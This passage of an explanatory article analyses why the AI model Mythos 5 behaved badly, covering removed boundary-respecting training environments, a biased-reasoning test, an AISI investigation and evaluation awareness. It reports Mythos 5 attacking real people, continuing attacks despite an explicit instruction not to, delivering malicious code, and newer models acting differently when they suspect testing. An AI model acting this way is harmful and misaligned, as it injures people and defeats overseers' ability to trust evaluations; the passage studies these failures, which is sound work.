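The test's 12 scenarios may also miss part of what went wrong with Mythos 5. Several older models scored worse than Mythos 5 on the test, with averages of up to 5.9. But in a simulation closer to the real incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 12–39% for seven other Claude models.

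Training could also have contributed without rewarding any bad reasoning. Many RL environments are simulations, so a model that concludes it is in one during training is usually right. Anthropic suggests that this may make its models assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. A search for biased reasoning could miss this, because the conclusion is correct in training and becomes wrong only when the model is using the real internet.

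### The environments that Anthropic removed

The clearest evidence of an omission comes from two versions of Mythos 5. One was trained on early versions of a few environments meant to teach the model to respect boundaries. In these environments, a legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible, and the model is rewarded only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle. The other was trained without them and with an added penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions.

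The version without the environments did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and there was weak evidence that the environments made the model lazy. Anthropic released the version without them, but now considers removing the environments a mistake that probably contributed to Mythos 5 being unusually misaligned compared with its more recent models.

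To measure the effect of such environments, Anthropic compared two models that continued from the same checkpoint midway through RL:

| | Average biased-reasoning score |
|---|---|
| Shared checkpoint | 5.2 |
| Released Mythos 5 | 4.1 |
| Version with more alignment environments | 2.8 |

The rest of the released model's RL lowered the score by 1.1 points, so it did not make the average worse. More alignment environments would apparently have lowered it by 2.4 points, which leaves a shortfall of 1.3 points whether the habit began in pretraining or early in RL.

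This comparison is better than one between Mythos 5 and a newer model, because the two versions share everything up to the checkpoint. But each version comes from only one training run, and the test has only 12 scenarios. Repeating both branches with new random seeds would show how much of the 1.3 points comes from the environments.

Even if the environments would have helped, it doesn't follow that Anthropic should have kept them. They were ready to use, but Anthropic had little evidence that they worked and some reason to think they did harm. The later experiment strengthens the case that leaving them out had a downside, but it can't show that the decision was unreasonable given what Anthropic knew at the time.

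### Outside evidence

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) investigated a separate incident in which Mythos 5 attacked real people during one of AISI's own tests. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in a simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the target was a real person or that the model was on the real internet. The more they added, the more often Mythos 5 acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. But it continued the attack in every run they observed, even with all 16 pieces. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

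Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may have worked better for direct questions than for long, difficult tasks, which resembles the gap between chat and agent work that Kutasov and colleagues describe. They also suspect that training that favors completing tasks contributed, which would mean that RL helped cause the failures as well as leaving them in place. They call their evidence for this relatively indirect because they didn't have enough information about Anthropic's training.

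Järviniemi and colleagues' results also complicate Anthropic's suggestion that better training environments explain the improvement in newer models. In a larger set of simulations, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. But the newer models were also much more likely to suspect they were being tested for alignment, so the researchers can't confidently credit the drop to better alignment.

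cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that awareness of being tested apparently influenced Mythos 5.2's choices in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behavior. Without that estimate, a lower failure rate in a newer model is weak evidence that its training removed the failure. The comparison from a shared Mythos 5 checkpoint is less affected, but the extra environments could still have made the model better at recognizing tests.

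Anthropic has also agreed to an independent investigation of its incidents by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers a different document and is based on that document alone. For the incident investigation, METR can examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. That could include the training details that the UK researchers lacked.
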